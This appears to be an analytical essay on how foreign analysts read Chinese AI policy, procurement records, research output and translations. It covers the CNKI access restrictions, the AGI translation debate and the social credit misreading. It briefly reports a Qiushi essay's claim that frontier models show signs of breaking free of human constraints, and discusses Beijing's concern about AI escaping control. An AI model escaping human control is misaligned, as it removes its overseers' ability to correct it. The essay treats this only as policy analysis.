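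The study has limits. It would count a company with hidden state backing as non-state. Its definition of AI was broad, covering hardware that "may" support it, and its second keyword list included words as general as "software" and "server". The contracts with a published price averaged only about $256,000, and the PLA's most important purchases are presumably secret. The researchers also report a 16 per cent rise in notices between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but their counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give a rise of 20 per cent.

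A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. The requests included software to combine data from many sensors and to help officers choose targets. A request shows only what a military unit wants, much like the Soviet proposals for a national computer network, and the supplier may fail to deliver it.

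### The CNKI restrictions

China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial database, is estimated to hold more than 90 per cent of China's scholarly publications, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China began investigating CNKI. South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reported that the regulator was concerned about "sensitive information" on major projects and core technologies. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* connects the investigation to new rules on sending data abroad.

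From 1 April 2023, CNKI's foreign subscribers could no longer download theses, conference proceedings or patents, according to the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). They also lost access to the national census and statistical yearbooks, but ordinary journals stayed open. Other Chinese services, including some that sold company records, restricted foreign users around the same time.

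In The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), researchers said they had found ways to keep working. Libraries looked for substitutes, and the University of California, for example, obtained temporary access to a different collection of yearbooks. Its access to CNKI began to return in March 2024, and by April it had the full thesis database again, according to the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). Some journal articles were still missing because of a separate copyright review.

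Because of that, a scholar at Berkeley can again download a thesis, but mapping a field requires bulk records of millions of papers. ETO reports that it and many other foreign organisations can no longer get these records from their former Chinese journal sources, so it has limited the Almanac to papers in English. Another CSET series, republished in Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), covers both English and Chinese, but it stops at 2023 and draws on the same incomplete corpus. The most complete maps of Chinese science may therefore be getting worse while language models make Chinese papers easier to read.

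Procurement notices partly fill the gap, and CSET's analysts have used them heavily. But Beijing could close this source too if foreign studies draw enough attention to it.

### Papers and working systems

Even a complete count of papers would be a poor measure of what China can build, partly because researchers tend to cite colleagues from their own country, which raises citation counts for countries with many researchers. The economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found in 2024 that this tendency was stronger in China than in any other major country, across nearly all scientific fields. After they corrected for it, China ranked fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Their study was not specific to AI, where Chinese work may have more foreign readers, but it is a good reason to be careful with China's 33 per cent share of highly cited papers.

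Companies also publish selectively. Industry produced over 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2025, but had only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 17 in 2021. State Grid, China's main electricity company, published 1,834 AI papers between 2019 and 2024, more than Baidu, Meta or Nvidia. DeepSeek is not among the ten most prolific companies, so an analyst who ranked companies by output would have missed it, although its few technical reports matter far more than their number suggests.

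The United States also leads in notable models, although China publishes more papers. Stanford's report lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. The web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35, perhaps because the research group that compiles the list keeps adding models. In both versions, the United States has about 1.7 times as many.

Military work is even harder to see in the literature because much of it never appears in any journal. Procurement records help because they can show the PLA adopting technology that others developed. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers, reports that the PLA has asked suppliers to install commercial language models from leading Chinese developers and has requested DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. The piece argues for tighter controls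 on computing power, and a request does not show that a system works or that soldiers use it. But a unit that buys an existing chatbot has no reason to write a research paper about it, so a map of the literature would miss the purchase.

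## Interpreting Chinese AI policy documents

The Chinese government publishes detailed plans for AI, but cities, scholars and companies that hope to influence it also publish their own. An analyst who can't tell them apart may repeat the CIA's mistake over cybernetics, when its staff treated Soviet scientists' proposals as state policy. A text is authoritative if its issuer has the power to set official policy or speak for it. Other texts are advocacy, even when their tone is confident.

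| Kind of text | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The Central Committee's resolution on reform, July 2024 | The highest; ministries have to act on it, though the wording is usually broad |
| State Council plan | The 2017 AI plan | Directs ministries and provinces, but sets no penalties for companies |
| Ministry rule | The 2023 measures on generative AI | Legally binding on companies |
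| Standard | The 2025 standard for labelling AI-generated content | Mandatory if its code begins "GB", voluntary if it begins "GB/T" |
| Local plan | Guangdong's 2024 measures on AI | Directs local officials; often has firm targets |
| Party journal | *Qiushi*'s November 2026 essay on AI governance | Shows what party editors will print; orders nobody to do anything |
| Scholar's draft or essay | A university's model AI law | None, unless officials adopt it |
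| Company statement | Alibaba's chief executive on AGI | Evidence of that company's plans |

Party decisions can take effect quickly. The Wire China credits the 2024 resolution with a law protecting private business that passed nine months later. Ministry rules affect companies most directly. Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't release it to the public until the internet regulator finished its rules months later.

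Scholars' essays are the easiest to misjudge, because some sound official. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di praises China's practical "AI plus" approach and compares it to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. His argument agrees with government policy, but he has no power to set that policy.

### Four questions to ask

An analyst can grade a text by asking four questions in order.

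1. **Who issued it?** Check every issuer, and whether the text is a draft. In January 2024 a single department of the industry ministry circulated draft guidelines for national AI standards. By the time the final version appeared that summer, the issuers included the national economic planner and the standards administration.
2. **Whom does it bind?** Look for the people it addresses and for what happens to anyone who ignores it.
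3. **Who pays?** A named fund or an amount of money counts for much more than a promise of "support".
4. **What happened next?** Look for ministry plans, local targets and explanations in the state press. This takes months, so any early grade should be provisional.

The table applies these questions to three texts.

| | 2017 AI plan | 2025 "AI Plus" opinions | 2026 *Qiushi* essay |
|---|---|---|---|
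| Issuer | State Council | State Council | The party's theory journal |
| Legal force | Government policy, still valid | Instructions to provinces and ministries | None |
| Budget | None in the plan; a research programme of about $300 million | None in the opinions; large state funds cover related fields | None |
| Follow-up | A three-year ministry plan with numerical targets | An eight-agency plan for manufacturing | A partial reprint on the journal's website |
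| Grade | Strong on direction, weak on money | The strongest guide to current policy | Weak as policy, useful as a signal |

### The two State Council plans

The State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (translation quoted in Triolo and Goodrich, 2018, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*). The ChinAI Archive lists the plan's output targets for the core AI industry as 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and over 1 trillion by 2030. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* classes the plan as government policy, so a company would not break the law by missing a target.

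Spending was modest compared with the plan's targets. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the government spent only about $300 million on its national AI "megaproject", and the money went to dozens of small research projects. Triolo and Goodrich point out that China's technology giants had been investing heavily in AI well before the plan. Analysts therefore can't credit the plan with everything Chinese companies achieved after 2017.

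In its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council told every province and ministry to spread AI through almost every part of the economy by 2035 (*Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, CSET translation, 2025). The opinions set a target of over 70 per cent adoption of "intelligent terminals" and AI agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Nobody has explained exactly how to measure adoption, so local officials have plenty of room to report success.

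Much of the money for AI comes through separate channels. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that sum includes loans and insurance as well as investment, and covers robotics and new materials as well as AI. Follow-up on AI Plus has been stronger. Beijing's city government had its own "AI+" plan for 2024 and 2025 before the State Council issued the full opinions, because national leaders had already announced the slogan.

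### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* is the journal in which the Communist Party's Central Committee explains its thinking to officials. On 16 November 2026 it published an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, signed Qing Yuan, probably a pen name. Its claim that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free of human constraints" attracted attention abroad. The author also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival.

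The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The rest of the essay is more conventional. It criticises export controls, praises a new AI organisation in Shanghai and recommends starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. The essay supports firm safety limits but does not call for slower development.

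Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the AI researcher Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports Sheehan's view along with some doubts. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of intelligence. That reading would weaken the suggestion of AI rapidly improving itself, but not the warning about human survival.

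The answers to the four questions support a cautious version of Sheehan's reading. The essay has no legal force or budget, and its author does not attribute the extinction warning to Xi Jinping. The demand that AI stay under human control has more authority, because Xi used almost the same words in a July speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But *Qiushi*'s editors evidently did not regret the extinction warning, because their website reprinted it on 27 November. The essay shows that officials can now discuss human extinction in a leading party journal, which is a real change even if no ministry acts on it.

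### One phrase, several translations

Luong and Johnson interpret *tongyong rengong zhineng* differently, partly because *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. If the phrase means artificial general intelligence, the Politburo was endorsing an attempt to match human abilities, but if it means general-purpose AI, the Politburo may simply have been reacting to ChatGPT, released five months earlier.

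The same problem affects titles. Beijing's city government soon issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* calls this "general artificial intelligence," while a CSET translation calls it "general purpose artificial intelligence." Johnson's Jamestown Foundation article, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, treats the measures as an AGI policy.

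CSET's specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term for "general purpose artificial intelligence" means AGI. A translator's note to *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu, says that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI. But William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, say that their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. They add that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea as AGI, and that writers often put "AGI" in brackets after it.

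Both sides may be right about different writers. Researchers who add "AGI" probably mean AGI, but officials may not. A few months after the Politburo meeting, an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. The industry ministry then invited projects to build data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips, half as many as DeepSeek later used to train V3. It put these projects in the same funding round as the metaverse. But the state-run *Economic Daily* offered a more ambitious definition that included autonomy and creativity, so the official press did not fully settle the matter.

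Johnson makes the strongest case that Beijing wants AGI. He shows that several provinces have programmes labelled AGI, and argues that Beijing treats advanced research and wide adoption as parts of one strategy. Some of his evidence is weaker. He cites a 2025 industry ministry meeting that discussed *tongyong* large models, but the officials were contrasting them with models for particular industries, so the word must mean "general-purpose" there. He also says AI Plus makes a form of AGI a national benchmark, but Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, points out in his newsletter that the initiative does not directly mention AGI.

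Analysts also disagree about a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. Johnson sees it as a tacit endorsement of AGI. That reading requires more assumptions than the one offered by a contributor to a DigiChina forum, who noticed that the official summary did not mention AGI or even large language models, and that the invited speaker was an older researcher known for computer vision.

The phrase reappeared in the five-year plan of March 2026, which calls for exploring ways to develop it. In an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one reader objected that the plan gave the subject less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Another replied that five-year plans affect officials' promotions, so a phrase there matters more than it did in 2017. Both points are fair, but "explore" is a much weaker instruction than a target with a date.

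"General-purpose AI" is the safer translation in government plans unless the text includes "AGI" or describes human-level ability. Translators should also print the Chinese phrase to show where they made a choice. Chinese analysts now face a similar problem with American documents. In September 2026 President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and the Chinese foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A translator who took the new term literally could conclude that every American AI programme aims to build superhuman machines.

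### The social credit score

The best-known Western misreading of Chinese technology policy began with a State Council document from June 2014, which outlined a "social credit system" to be built by 2020. The system was meant to make companies, courts, officials and individuals more trustworthy by sharing records of broken rules and unpaid debts. Western journalists and campaigners soon reported that the government would give every citizen a single score based on their shopping, friends and political opinions.

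Claims that China gives every citizen a social credit score combined several different things. In 2015, Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial launched Sesame Credit, an optional scheme that scored customers between 350 and 950. The city of Rongcheng started its residents at 1,000 points and added or subtracted points for their conduct. Neither was a national system, and the State Council's outline for social credit had not proposed a score for every citizen.

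Specialists corrected the story by going back to the documents. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law, had translated the outline in 2014. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School compared the popular claims with the Chinese texts in a 2017 article. Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, later found a fragmented collection of databases and blacklists that dealt mostly with companies. Asking the four questions would have raised doubts much earlier, because no national law created a universal score and the local experiments differed.

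The real social credit system could still be harsh. Courts blacklisted people who had not obeyed judgments, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets. In 2020 the State Council told agencies to stop inventing penalties without a legal basis. So critics were right to worry about unfair punishment, although they had misunderstood how the system worked.

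Daum's article did not reach everyone who needed the correction. Ten months later, in October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence said China was building "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

### Who translates and explains the documents

A handful of small organisations do most of this work in public.

| Organisation | Support | Main output |
|---|---|---|
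| DigiChina | Based at Stanford University | Translations and forums where specialists discuss a new text |
| CSET | $55 million over five years from the foundation Open Philanthropy, at its launch in 2019 | Translations and studies of Chinese AI |
| MERICS | Founded in 2013 by a German foundation, Stiftung Mercator | Analysis for European readers |
| Concordia AI | A social enterprise in Beijing | Reports on Chinese AI safety |
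| Carnegie Endowment | Its endowment and outside donors | Sheehan's research on how Beijing makes AI policy |
| ChinAI | Voluntary payments from readers | Jeffrey Ding's translations of Chinese writing on AI |
| ChinaTalk | Subscribers and sponsors | A newsletter and podcast |

CSET's founding grant was $11 million a year for all its research, compared with about $80 million a year for the public translation centre that Congress considered in 2024. CSET hires an outside company to translate documents, and a CSET editor checks the work. The catalogue numbers of its translations had passed 650 by the time it translated the AI Plus opinions.

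Translation speed varies a great deal. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the national AI plan appeared 12 days after the Chinese text. CSET's translation of the final AI standards guidelines is dated 1 October 2025, 15 months after Chinese officials posted them. Companies and engineers may need the standards more urgently than the national plan, but journalists and politicians pay less attention to the standards.

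Translation quality also depends on a few careful readers. In an online discussion of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), the computer engineer Wei Dai found errors in an English translation of the national plan and retranslated part of it. No organisation has a duty to follow every ministry, update old translations or record how a phrase changes. FBIS had permanent staff who did this kind of work during the Cold War.

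Location also limits what these organisations can learn or publish. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and can meet Chinese researchers easily, but it has to consider how the authorities will react to what it publishes. China sanctioned MERICS in March 2021 and banned its staff from the country, which makes it harder for them to meet researchers there.

### Whether officials use the work

Some of this work reaches American officials. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through the economy and were not trying to achieve AGI. His written testimony linked to DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan and CSET's translation of the AI Plus opinions. This shows only that Congress received the evidence. The hearing was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", so its organisers were mainly interested in theft.

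Other influences may be stronger. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The commission later published Luong's paper, which gives a more modest reading of Beijing's phrase. After Trump's inauguration, Scale AI executive Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

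People in the AI industry also often base strategy on guesses about China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes many conversations in which people admitted they were not China experts and then defended a strategy that depended on understanding China. Thompson asked a dozen specialists for their views, and even they disagreed. Sheehan said China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who called himself an outlier, thought Chinese companies were more serious about AGI than most people believe. Both could be right, since Sheehan was talking about political leaders and Chorzempa about companies.

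### Concern, diplomacy or both

Analysts also disagree about why Chinese officials warn of losing control of AI. The best evidence that the concern is real comes from documents written for Chinese officials, since diplomatic gestures are aimed at foreign audiences. The 2024 party resolution called for a system to oversee AI safety. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) notes that the Central Committee listed AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters. Beijing's 2023 city measures encouraged work on making AI systems follow human intentions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers.

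But the same language is useful abroad. *Qiushi* published its essay three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Graylin and colleagues report that the Shanghai organisation praised in the essay has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. It mainly aims to help developing countries build AI. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), by Li Yan of a Chinese state think tank, moves from the dangers of a powerful American model to China's "constructive role". Li was writing in English for foreign readers, so some national promotion is unsurprising.

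Chinese officials may also worry about different AI risks than foreigners do. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Colville warns in *How China Sees AI Safety* that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from foreign ones. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote an essay on AI risks that did not mention extinction. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen's main concern was deepfakes and influence operations that could damage social stability, followed by cyberattacks. Beijing had also just dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering".

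The evidence best fits a mixture of motives. Beijing seems to take loss of control seriously as one risk among many, and it also uses the subject to win support for its own institutions. A costly decision would be better evidence of concern than another speech. In 2023, Chinese regulators made companies wait months to release chatbots while they wrote rules, largely because of what the chatbots might say. If regulators held back a profitable model because it might escape human control, the case that Beijing is really concerned about that risk would be much stronger.
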